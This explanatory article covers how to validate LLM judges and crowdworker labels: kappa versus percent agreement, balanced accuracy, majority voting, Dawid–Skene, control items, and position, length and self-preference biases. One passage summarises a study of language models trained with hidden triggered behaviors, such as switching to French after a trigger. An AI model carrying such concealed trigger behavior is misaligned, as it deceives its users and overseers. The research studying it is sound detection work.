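Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both 1 when two sets of scores rank the answers in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. Neither depends on the level of the scores. If a judge rates every answer exactly one point below the experts, the correlation is 1 even though the judge never gives the right score.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 LLM judges, first requiring a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores and then comparing each judge's kappa with the agreement among the humans. Of the 36 judges that met the correlation threshold, nine failed the kappa comparison.

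### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.48

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made the largest comparison of percent agreement and kappa for LLM judges in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions from 2023, every judge's "exact match" with human labels was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with an exact match of 0.849.

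Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second answer better, or tie), so they put chance agreement at about one third. They say an exact match of 0.80 to 0.85 then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

An exact match of 0.85 is inconsistent with a kappa of 0.48 if people use the three labels about equally often. Chance agreement would then be about one third, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667 = 0.775. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%.

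A better explanation is that the two measures cover different items. When Norman and colleagues calculate exact match, they leave out comparisons that people called a tie. Their kappa appears to include them, since a chance rate of one third only makes sense with three labels. A judge that rarely calls a tie will get most of those comparisons wrong.

The original results from Zheng and colleagues support this, since including ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people from 85% to 66%. If chance agreement is one third, 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49, almost exactly the value Norman and colleagues report for a typical judge. By this estimate, leaving ties out of one measure accounts for about 20 points of a 37-point gap, and correcting for chance accounts for about 17. The split is approximate because chance agreement varies with how often each judge calls a tie.

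The RewardBench benchmark labels one answer in each pair as better and has no ties, so the reported kappa can be checked against exact match. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half, and GPT-5.4's exact match of 0.940 should give a kappa of 0.880, close to the 0.879 that Norman and colleagues report.

They also attribute the smaller gap on RewardBench to less balanced labels, but less balanced labels would make the gap larger. Chance agreement is lowest when labels are balanced and rises when one label dominates, as in the example with 10% harmful answers. The gap is small on RewardBench mainly because the judges make few mistakes there. With two balanced labels, the gap equals the error rate.

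The kappas are still informative. The original human evaluators on MT-Bench agreed with each other 63% of the time, with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. A kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench is therefore less poor than it sounds next to "85% agreement". Low values are to be expected when people disagree this much about which answer they prefer.

JudgeBench, whose labels depend on whether answers are objectively correct, separates the judges much better than MT-Bench does. The 21 judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench and from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so the MT-Bench ranking would have been little help to an evaluator who needs a judge to spot factual errors.

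Norman and colleagues recommend reporting kappa or alpha alongside any exact-match figure, which is good advice as long as both figures cover the same items. It also helps to report how often each evaluator calls a tie. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI responses, reports these rates because large differences between them change both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

### Why verbal labels for kappa don't settle anything

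Many studies translate kappa into words using a scale from Landis and Koch. On this scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch introduced these bands to discuss their multiple sclerosis example and called them "clearly arbitrary". *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review, found that most studies in its field use them anyway.

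*Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter scale by McHugh, on which a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". The example judge's kappa of 0.675 is "substantial" on the first scale but "moderate" on McHugh's. At 2% prevalence, the same judge's kappa drops to "fair" and "minimal" respectively, even though its error rate is no higher on either kind of answer.

That article argues for the stricter scale on the grounds that calling 61% agreement "substantial" would be misleading in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate is serious. This confuses kappa with percent agreement. The example judge has a kappa of 0.675 but disagrees with the physicians on 6.5% of answers, not the third that reading kappa as percent agreement would imply.

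*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a set of statistics notes, observes that how much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for, so stricter bands wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Comparing kappas between studies is also of limited use, because prevalence and the number of categories affect them. Evaluators learn more by comparing the judge's kappa with the kappa between experts on the same items, and then looking at the two kinds of error separately.

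### The case for balanced accuracy

Evaluators choosing between several judges often want a single number to compare them by. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that it should be the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the example judge this is (0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.875, whatever the prevalence. A judge that never flags anything gets 0.5, as does one that guesses at random.

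Their argument starts from how a judge distorts a measured rate. If a share *x* of a system's answers is harmful, the judge will flag

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

The difference between two systems' flagged rates is the difference between their true rates multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is called Youden's J. The example judge has a J of 0.75. Suppose one system gives harmful answers 10% of the time and another 2%. The judge flags 12.5% and 6.5%, so a true difference of 8 points shrinks to 6. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference, and ranking judges by balanced accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by J.

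Collot and colleagues describe a real case with 1,000 labeled responses, of which 83 were violations. Judge A caught 63 of the violations with 133 false alarms, and judge B caught 47 with 69 false alarms. Judge B scores higher on percent agreement (90% against 85%) and kappa (0.42 against 0.38). Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75), and Collot and colleagues say judge A is the correct choice.

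Which judge is better depends on the purpose. For estimating the violation rate, judge B's raw figure of 11.6% is closer to the true 8.3% than judge A's 19.6%, though statistical correction can address this error. As a filter, judge A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy always implies such a trade-off. In this sample it counts one missed violation as heavily as 11 false alarms, only because safe responses are 11 times as common.

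Even for comparing systems, J alone isn't enough to choose a judge, because it ignores random variation. Judge A flags more responses than judge B, so its totals vary more from sample to sample. At a prevalence near 8%, this almost cancels the advantage of its higher J, and judge A would need only about 2% fewer responses than judge B to detect a small difference between two systems.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that ranked the systems most accurately 75% of the time, compared with 68% for percent agreement and 62% for F1, which combines sensitivity and precision. The simulation didn't include kappa. It drew the judges' error rates at random, so about half the judges were worse than guessing, and the advantage of balanced accuracy could be smaller among competent judges.

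Balanced accuracy is still a sensible default for choosing a judge that will be used to compare how often systems misbehave. It requires labels that evaluators are willing to treat as correct, so it doesn't replace kappa for measuring how well two experts agree. It also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every system. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail if a judge favors its own family of models.

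### Choosing the level to validate

Evaluators can measure agreement on single items, each criterion, the ranking of systems, or the final figure they plan to publish. High agreement at one level doesn't guarantee high agreement at another.

Pooling labels across criteria can give a high kappa to a judge that ignores the answers. Suppose experts find that 95% of answers meet one criterion and 5% meet another. A judge that always says "met" for the first and "not met" for the second agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Across both criteria, half of the labels are "met", so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.90, but kappa within each criterion is 0. Rubrics with many criteria can have this problem, so evaluators should calculate chance-corrected agreement for each criterion before pooling the labels.

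A judge that is unreliable on single items can still rank systems correctly, because random errors average out. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60% of comparisons, and a judge agrees with them in 65%, with errors that don't depend on the system. The judge will pick X in 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53% of comparisons. X's lead is much smaller, but with enough comparisons X will still rank first. If the judge also has a bias that lowers X's share by five percentage points, X gets 48% and collecting more comparisons won't correct the ranking.

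Han and Kim (2026) measured both levels on the same data in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Five LLM judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous AI responses. Item-level kappa ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. The two judges with the highest kappas, 0.27 and 0.30, ranked the nine systems almost as the users' votes did, with a tau of 0.89, meaning each put two of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. The judge with the lowest kappa put 15 pairs in the wrong order, close to the 18 expected from guessing.

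Before collecting the main results, Han and Kim predicted that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. Some of the low item-level agreement probably comes from the study's design. Each comparison had only one user's vote, and Han and Kim kept only votes that picked a winner but let the judges call ties. Every tie therefore counted as a disagreement, and the judges called ties in 12% to 22% of comparisons.

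*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) found a similar difference between label agreement and ranking agreement for search results. Some simple automatic labels had low alpha with official human labels, but the rankings of search systems based on the two sets of labels had a tau above 0.85. Another set, based on a keyword-matching formula, produced a negative tau because the formula gave the highest scores to passages that similar keyword-based systems retrieve.

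A high rank correlation can also come mostly from easy comparisons. If a judge reverses the top three of 12 systems but ranks the rest correctly, tau is still 0.91. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises this concern about search evaluation, where researchers often need to separate a few strong systems that differ only slightly. Evaluators who need to make such distinctions should check the order of those systems separately.

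Evaluators who want to publish a score need more than a correct ranking. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, used six LLM judges to grade the same answers. Stricter judges gave lower scores but ranked the systems in the same order. With a pass mark of 50 out of 100, the share of answers that pass therefore depends on the judge. The ranking could also be wrong even though the judges agreed on it, because they are all LLMs and could share the same mistakes.

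In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) decided what to validate by working back from the claims they wanted to make. They studied language models with hidden behaviors, such as switching to French after a trigger, and compared a new method for making the models describe those behaviors with an older one. LLM judges decided whether each description was right, sorted the wrong ones by type, and classified the right ones as broad or narrow. Some labels combined several judge decisions. Kutsyk and Zieliński reasoned that such a label could be wrong even if most of the decisions behind it were correct, so they validated the final label on each response.

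Six raters, four people and two LLMs, relabeled samples of 173, 97 and 69 responses for the three tasks. The judges' kappas with the raters' majority were 0.53, 0.38 and 0.15. When Kutsyk and Zieliński re-estimated the results using the raters' votes, the same method still had the higher share of correct descriptions in six of seven settings.

The effect sizes held up less well. According to the LLM judge, the new method cut the rate of made-up behaviors from 59% to 29%. Estimates based on all raters' votes showed a smaller drop, from 59% to 35%. In one setting, the judge counted 420 broad descriptions, but the raters' votes implied only about 110 to 150. The re-estimates for individual settings are rough because they rest on about seven responses for each method and verdict.

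This check also did not directly validate the main published figure, which counted the new method as successful on a prompt if at least one of five responses described the behavior correctly. This rule magnifies false positives. If a judge has a specificity of 0.95 and its errors are independent, it will wrongly accept at least one of five incorrect responses 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). To validate a figure like this directly, evaluators would need raters to label all five responses for a random sample of prompts, then compare the success rate based on the raters' labels with the one based on the judge's.

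## How crowdworkers err and how their labels are combined

One crowdworker is usually less accurate than one expert, so evaluators have several workers label each item and combine the labels. This works well when workers make different mistakes, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. When workers make the same mistake, combining labels helps little and can make the result worse.

### Which mistakes more workers can fix

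Random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, are the easiest to fix, since two workers rarely slip on the same item.

More workers also help with inattention if careless workers answer at random, but often they don't. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to decide whether a statement was consistent with a source text, with three workers labeling each of 400 items. Nahum and colleagues rejected 49% of the submissions, often because the worker's explanation was meaningless or copied. Even the labels they accepted matched only 60.5% of the time, a kappa of 0.07. When all three workers said "consistent", the statement was inconsistent in 37.9% of cases. Finding a contradiction takes careful reading, so workers who skim tend to give the same wrong answer.

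A worker who misreads the guideline does limited damage if the others read it correctly. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), groups of three students labeled the opinions in German restaurant reviews. Two students marked every topic that a review didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. Agreement was about 51% in two of the five batches, compared with 82% to 85% in the others. But models trained on the students' majority labels did about as well as those trained on the other groups' labels, so voting seems to have removed most of the errors. It couldn't have done so if most of the students had misread the guideline.

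When workers don't know the answer, the accuracy of their combined labels depends on how they guess. Li (2024) reanalyzed several quizzes that crowdworkers had taken (*A Comparative Study on Annotation Quality of Crowdsourcing and LLM*). In one, 55 workers chose the Japanese name of each of 20 Pokémon from six options. The average worker got 28% right, but the most popular answer was right 65% of the time. Workers who knew a name agreed on it, while the others spread their guesses over the wrong ones.

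On a quiz about the effects and side effects of medicines, 45 workers averaged 48%, and their most popular answer was right on 67% of the questions. With five workers picked at random, the most popular answer was right on 57%, so adding 40 more gained only ten points. The best worker scored 92%, but evaluators would have needed the correct answers to identify that worker.

The hardest errors to fix come from a lay view that differs from the professional one. Nahum and colleagues also examined existing ratings of 1,600 news summaries. The crowdworkers agreed with one another almost as well as the experts did (an alpha of 0.50 compared with 0.58), yet their ratings barely correlated with the experts'. Crowdworkers can also share too generous a standard, as they have when rating empathy. Hiring more of them measures the lay view more precisely, which is useful only for learning what lay people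 think.

### The arithmetic of majority voting

Suppose each of five workers is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Five fairly poor workers are therefore right 84% of the time as a group.

Suppose that a fifth of the items contain a trap, such as a drug interaction that most people have never heard of. Workers are right 80% of the time on the ordinary items but only 30% of the time on the traps. Their average accuracy is still 70%. A majority vote of five workers is right on 94% of the ordinary items and 16% of the traps, which makes it right on 79% overall.

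| Workers per item | Accuracy of the majority if every item is equally hard | Accuracy if a fifth of the items are traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 13 | 94% | 81% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

When the items include traps, accuracy peaks at just under 81% with 13 workers. It then falls toward 80% as the crowd grows, because a very large crowd will almost certainly get the ordinary items right and the traps wrong.

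Agreement between workers doesn't reveal shared errors. Two workers agree on 58% of items when every item is equally hard and on 66% when a fifth are traps that most workers get wrong, so the crowd with the shared errors looks more reliable.

Evaluators with expert labels can look for errors that workers share by comparing the majority's actual accuracy with the accuracy that independent errors would produce. Li's data include a task from Snow and colleagues in which ten workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average worker was right 84% of the time. If errors were independent and the items equally hard, the majority of ten would be right about 99% of the time, but it was right 92%. Mistakes in the reference labels may explain some of this gap.

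### Weighting workers with the Dawid–Skene model

Majority voting gives careful and careless workers equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each worker's accuracy without knowing any of the correct labels. It assumes that every item has one true label and that each worker has a fixed error table, which gives the probability that the worker will choose each label when a given label is true. For yes-or-no labels, the table amounts to the worker's sensitivity and specificity.

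The method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the tables:

1. For each item, take the share of workers who chose each label as a first guess at the probability that the label is true.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and use them to calculate the prevalence of each label and every worker's error table.
3. Use the prevalence and the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
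4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For safe and harmful answers, the calculation in step 3 is

P(harmful) = *πH* ÷ [*πH* + (1 − *π*)*S*]

As before, *π* is the prevalence of harmful answers. *H* is the product of the workers' probabilities of giving the labels they gave if the answer is harmful, and *S* is the same product if the answer is safe.

Suppose 10% of answers are harmful. One careful worker flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of safe ones. Two careless workers each flag 60% of harmful answers and 30% of safe ones. If only the careful worker flags an answer, the probability of that combination of labels is *H* = 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for a harmful answer and *S* = 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0098 for a safe one. The probability that the answer is harmful is therefore 62%, so the model labels it harmful even though two of the three workers labeled it safe.

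The model needs many labels from each worker. It beat majority voting on one of Li's six quizzes, tied on one and lost on four, probably because each worker answered only 20 to 36 questions. Each worker's error table has 12 numbers to estimate when questions have four options, and 30 when they have six.

More seriously, the model assumes that workers' errors are independent given the true label. Suppose five workers label 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. Sixty of the harmful answers are obviously dangerous, and everyone flags them. The other 40 recommend a dangerous combination of drugs, and only one worker, a former nurse, flags them. Nobody flags a safe answer.

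The model estimates that only 60 answers are harmful, that four of the workers make no errors, and that the nurse raises 40 false alarms. These estimates fit the labels exactly, so the labels alone can't show that they are wrong. They rely on agreement as evidence of accuracy, but here the four workers who agree are wrong.

### What expert-labeled control items add

A control item is an expert-labeled item that evaluators mix in with the rest without telling the workers. Evaluators can then compare workers' labels with expert labels rather than with the crowd's.

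If physicians label a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 answers, they should find about ten harmful ones, including four with the drug combination. On these control items, four workers catch six of the ten and the nurse catches all ten. Evaluators can then see that the crowd systematically misses some harmful answers and that the nurse's flags deserve attention even when nobody else agrees.

Adding the 100 expert labels to the Dawid–Skene model isn't enough to correct the other answers, because the 900 answers without expert labels outweigh the control items. The model still classes the remaining 36 drug combinations as safe. A better method is to calculate the error tables from the control items alone, then use them to combine the workers' labels on everything else. This requires enough control items to produce reliable tables and at least one worker who knows the answer. When no worker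 knows it, the crowd's labels can't correct the error, even if the control items reveal it.

Control items also help remove poor workers, although short tests misclassify many workers. If workers must get at least eight of ten control items right, a worker with a true accuracy of 90% passes 93% of the time, but a worker with a true accuracy of 70% passes 38% of the time.

*If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a careful version of this process. Workers had to pass a paid qualification task before sorting 3,177 pieces of text from biomedical abstracts into background, purpose, method, finding or other. The researchers released the abstracts in four batches of 50, and one researcher labeled ten abstracts in each batch. They inspected the labels of workers who scored badly on those abstracts, often disagreed with the majority, or overused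 "other", and removed the workers who were clearly careless.

One study collected 20 labels per item through each of two interfaces and tried eight ways of combining them, including Dawid–Skene. The best result was 81.5% accuracy, so almost a fifth of the final labels were wrong even with good workers. GPT-4, which is now an old model, scored 83.6% on its own. If the workers' errors had been independent, combining their labels would have produced a much better result, so the workers probably found many of the same items difficult.

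### Why results differ by task

The number of crowdworkers needed to replace one expert depends on whether workers can find the answer in the item itself, how carefully they have to read, and whether something in the item misleads most of them. Even within Snow and colleagues' headline task, the number varied from one emotion to another.

Crowdworkers can do well on technical material when the answer is in the text. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, had workers read 975 sentences from medical abstracts and choose how two marked terms were related, for example whether one treats or causes the other. Fifteen workers labeled each sentence. One medical student, who had just taken a US licensing exam, also judged each sentence. Dumitrache and colleagues scored both sets of labels with F1:

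| Relation | 15 crowdworkers | One medical student |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.907 | 0.844 |
| Treat | 0.966 | 0.912 |

The difference was statistically significant only for "treat". The crowd's labels cost $0.66 per sentence and the student's cost $2.00. Results did not improve noticeably beyond about ten workers, which is more than most projects use.

The students marked a relation as present because they knew it was medically true, even when the sentence didn't state it. The crowd mostly avoided this mistake. For example, one sentence was about the first person to describe the relation between hemophilia and a joint disease, and the students labeled it as saying that one causes the other. Crowdworkers were more likely to notice a treatment mentioned in the sentence and apply it to the wrong pair of terms. Different workers made this mistake on different sentences, so voting removed much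 of it.

The comparison somewhat favors the crowd. Dumitrache and colleagues chose the share of votes needed for a "yes" using the same sentences on which they reported the scores. Their team also decided who was right when the crowd and the student disagreed, and dropped sentences it couldn't settle. However, the crowd also did about as well as the students or better at a lower cutoff, so the choice of cutoff probably doesn't explain the whole result. The study shows that a crowd can match one medical student at reading medical sentences, but it didn't test whether a crowd can tell if a medical claim is true.

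Pooling also helped in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025), where five crowdworkers judged whether Reddit comments targeted a person or group. Individual workers had an average kappa of 0.36 with one another, but their majority label had a kappa of 0.58 with the experts' final label. The average kappa between individual experts was also 0.58, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the crowd's figure compares two pooled labels, which contain less random error than individual experts' labels.

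Donhauser and colleagues tested an easy and a hard version of a labeling task. In the easy version, labelers chose which topics a restaurant review mentioned and whether the opinion on each was positive, negative, neutral or mixed. In the hard version, they also marked the exact words that named the topic. Three crowdworkers or three students labeled each sentence, an LLM labeled it five times, and one expert revised existing labels. For each group, the table shows how well the labelers agreed and how well a language model fine-tuned on the group's final labels performed, both as F1 out of 100.

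| Labels from | Agreement, easy | Agreement, hard | Trained model, easy | Trained model, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 79 | 32 | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63 | 51 | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| LLM | 97 | 90 | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | – | – | 86.4 | 71.5 |

In a task that involved marking phrases in restaurant reviews, a model trained on an expert's labels beat one trained on crowdworkers' labels by six points on the hard version, but the two performed about equally on the easy version. Many crowdworkers marked too many words or split one phrase into several. Marking these phrases requires no professional knowledge, so the workers needed training and practice more than expertise.

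The LLM's high agreement shows only that one model's labels are consistent with each other. The trained models' scores are also only indirect evidence of label quality, because training can average out random errors in the labels. Those errors remain when an evaluator publishes the labels themselves.

Crowds do much worse when an answer is fluent but false. For *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), GPT-4 wrote correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions. One flawed answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The evaluators were 377 experienced Mechanical Turk workers and 20 "experts", who had master's degrees but no particular training in the subjects. They compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji converted the evaluators' choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will win.

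The crowd rated correct answers at 1091 and equally long answers with several major errors at 1025. This gap means workers would prefer the correct answer only about 59% of the time, counting each tie as half a preference. The experts' ratings were 1162 and 892, which means they would prefer the correct answer 83% of the time. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their figures are less precise.

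Workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, which scored 970. They would pick the long false answer about 58% of the time. If that rate held for every question and nobody called a tie, a majority of five workers would pick it 64% of the time, so taking the majority vote would increase the error. When asked about accuracy separately, workers still gave short answers nearly the same rating whether they were correct (963) or contained major errors (955).

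Of these results, this one is the most relevant to evaluating AI systems, because their wrong answers are usually well written. Crowdworkers may be good enough to judge whether an answer mentions calling an ambulance, but they are a poor choice for judging whether the recommended dose is right unless the evaluators give them the correct dose to compare it with.

### When crowdworkers use LLMs

Crowd labels can still be valuable when an LLM is more accurate. He et al. found that the best method for combining GPT-4's labels with the crowd's reached 87.5% accuracy, higher than either alone. The crowd was better at recognizing findings, and GPT-4 was better at the other categories. Combining the labels only helps if the workers do the task themselves.

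Many crowdworkers have used an LLM to do writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognize ChatGPT's summaries and checked its results against records of typing and pasting. They estimated that workers had used an LLM for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. With so few summaries, the true share could be from about 20% to 61%.

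Later measurements differ greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who repeatedly copied questions and pasted in answers, or who admitted using AI. These made up 84% of the 49 participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% of the 50 on Prolific. The Prolific figure is more useful now that Mechanical Turk is closed, but it represents only four people, and the true rate on Prolific could plausibly be between 2% and 19%.

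Simple measures to stop crowdworkers from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no use, though a drop from four people to none could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use to at least 27.5%, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

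Researchers also have trouble recognizing LLM use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowdworkers said they had seen LLM-generated ones. Most of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign, but the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using LLMs took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes, compared with six).

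All these figures are for written answers, and nobody knows how often workers use LLMs to choose a label or a rating. They may do so less often, since clicking a button is easier than copying a question into a chatbot. Xu and Malkin found some indirect evidence for this in their survey, where suspected LLM users got a simple multiple-choice question right only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else, although the leading chatbots answered it correctly. The suspected users may have used an LLM for the writing and clicked through the rest carelessly. But the survey predates the widespread availability of AI agents that can operate a browser and complete a whole task without copying or pasting.

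If workers use LLMs to label items, the crowd is no longer an independent check on an LLM judge. Suppose a judge and the workers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items, with independent errors. A worker then agrees with the judge 68% of the time. If 40% of the workers instead copy their answers from the model used as the judge, average agreement rises to 81%, although neither the judge nor the workers have become more accurate. Majority voting also becomes less reliable, because if three of five workers copy the same model, its answer always wins.

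A label has no writing style that could show a worker copied it from an LLM. Nahum and colleagues required a short explanation with each label, which gave them some text to inspect. Ordinary control items won't catch workers whose LLM answers them correctly, but control items that the LLM judge is known to get wrong should help. If the judge is wrong on 20 control items and workers normally make the same mistake on about six of them, a worker who repeats 18 of the judge's mistakes is probably copying from it or from a similar model.

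## How LLM judges err and how the errors are exposed

LLM judges are much easier to test than crowdworkers. Evaluators can show a judge the same two answers in both orders, pad one of them with filler, or take away the source text, and do this thousands of times at little cost. In each such test, or probe, they change one thing and check whether the verdict responds as it should. Probes can expose some errors without any expert labels, but others, such as accepting wrong answers, show up only when the evaluators already know which answers are wrong.

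### The order of the answers

A judge with position bias favors an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To find this bias, evaluators run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, it is choosing by position.

Norman and colleagues ran this probe on their 21 judges, using the general chat questions of MT-Bench. They measured position bias as the absolute difference between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer won. The scores ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 0.045. Small, cheap models tended to do worst, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. The researchers switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison even, so judges that reason first may behave differently.

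A judge can have a low score and still be quite inconsistent, because the score measures only the net effect. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013 but changed its verdict on 13.7% of pairs after a swap, presumably because it favored the first position on some pairs and the second on others. The flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change, is therefore more useful to anyone who relies on individual verdicts.

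The flip rate is also easier to interpret than the bias score. Qwen 3 8B had a flip rate of 18.9% and a bias score of 0.192. If every verdict picked a winner, that many flips could move the first answer's share of verdicts at most 9.5 percentage points from one half, too little to account for that score. Ties may explain the difference. If a tie counts as a win for neither position, a judge that calls many ties gets a high bias score even if it favors neither position.

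Flips become more common when the answers are hard to judge. The average flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2%. Evaluators should measure the flip rate on their own material, since a rate measured on general chat may greatly understate it.

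The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie unless the same answer wins twice, which doubles the number of judgments. Showing each pair once in a random order avoids the extra judgments and stops the bias from favoring one system, but the wrong verdicts remain and shrink the measured gap between systems. Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias.

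### Why repeating a judgment doesn't expose a constant error

Suppose a judge's score is the true score plus a constant error *b* and a random error that changes from run to run. Averaging *n* runs divides the variance of the random error by *n* but leaves *b* unchanged. Every run contains the same *b*, so the runs can agree perfectly however large *b* is.

In the audit by Norman and colleagues, two judges gave highly consistent results across repeated runs but still showed position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of any judge tested, 0.992, and also the highest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Reliability was high partly because the runs used a temperature of 0, at which a model nearly always produces its most probable output. Swapping the answers exposes the bias because it changes the order that causes it.

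### Length and style

Norman and colleagues measured length bias as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length matters much less than it did in 2023, but they warn that they used only one pairwise prompt.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a strong association between the length of a medical answer and how high LLM judges ranked it. Eight current models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average and scored 0.59 points more on a five-point scale. In simulated consultations with patients, doubling the length was associated with a gain of 1.7 to 3 places.

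Neither study separates length from quality. Longer medical answers may deserve a higher rank, especially when completeness is one of the criteria, as it was here. A correlation near zero doesn't rule out length bias either, because a judge that rewards length could still show no correlation if the longer answers are slightly worse. The low correlations from general chat are therefore weak evidence that a judge of medical answers is free of length bias.

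Evaluators can test whether length sways an LLM judge by padding an answer with repetition, or condensing it without losing any facts, and seeing whether the score changes. They can test style in the same way by removing headings or rewriting an answer in plainer language. Ansari and colleagues cite a more extreme test, in which long responses still scored highly after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Narrow criteria, such as whether the answer gives the right dose, should reduce the effect of length and style.

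### Favoring its own answers

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own model's answers more highly than they deserve. Counting how often a judge ranks its own answer first isn't enough to show this, because that answer may really be the best. Ansari and colleagues instead kept the answer fixed and changed the judge:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

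If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the answer has gained two places.

| Judge | Places gained by its own answers | Rivals it ranked below its own answer | Average rank of its answers (all judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% | 4.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% | 3.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | 1.89 |
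| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | 6.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% | 4.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% | 4.39 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 6.99 |

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges mostly agreed with that ranking. The Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, but still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

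The method slightly overstates the bias because each of the other judges, when it ranks its own answer higher, pushes the other seven answers down by a seventh as much on average. If every judge had the same bias *b*, the measured figure would be 8*b*/7, so 1.22 corresponds to a true bias of about 1.07 places. Including a judge in the average it is compared with understates the bias instead. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) shows that with five judges this shrinks every measured bias by 20%.

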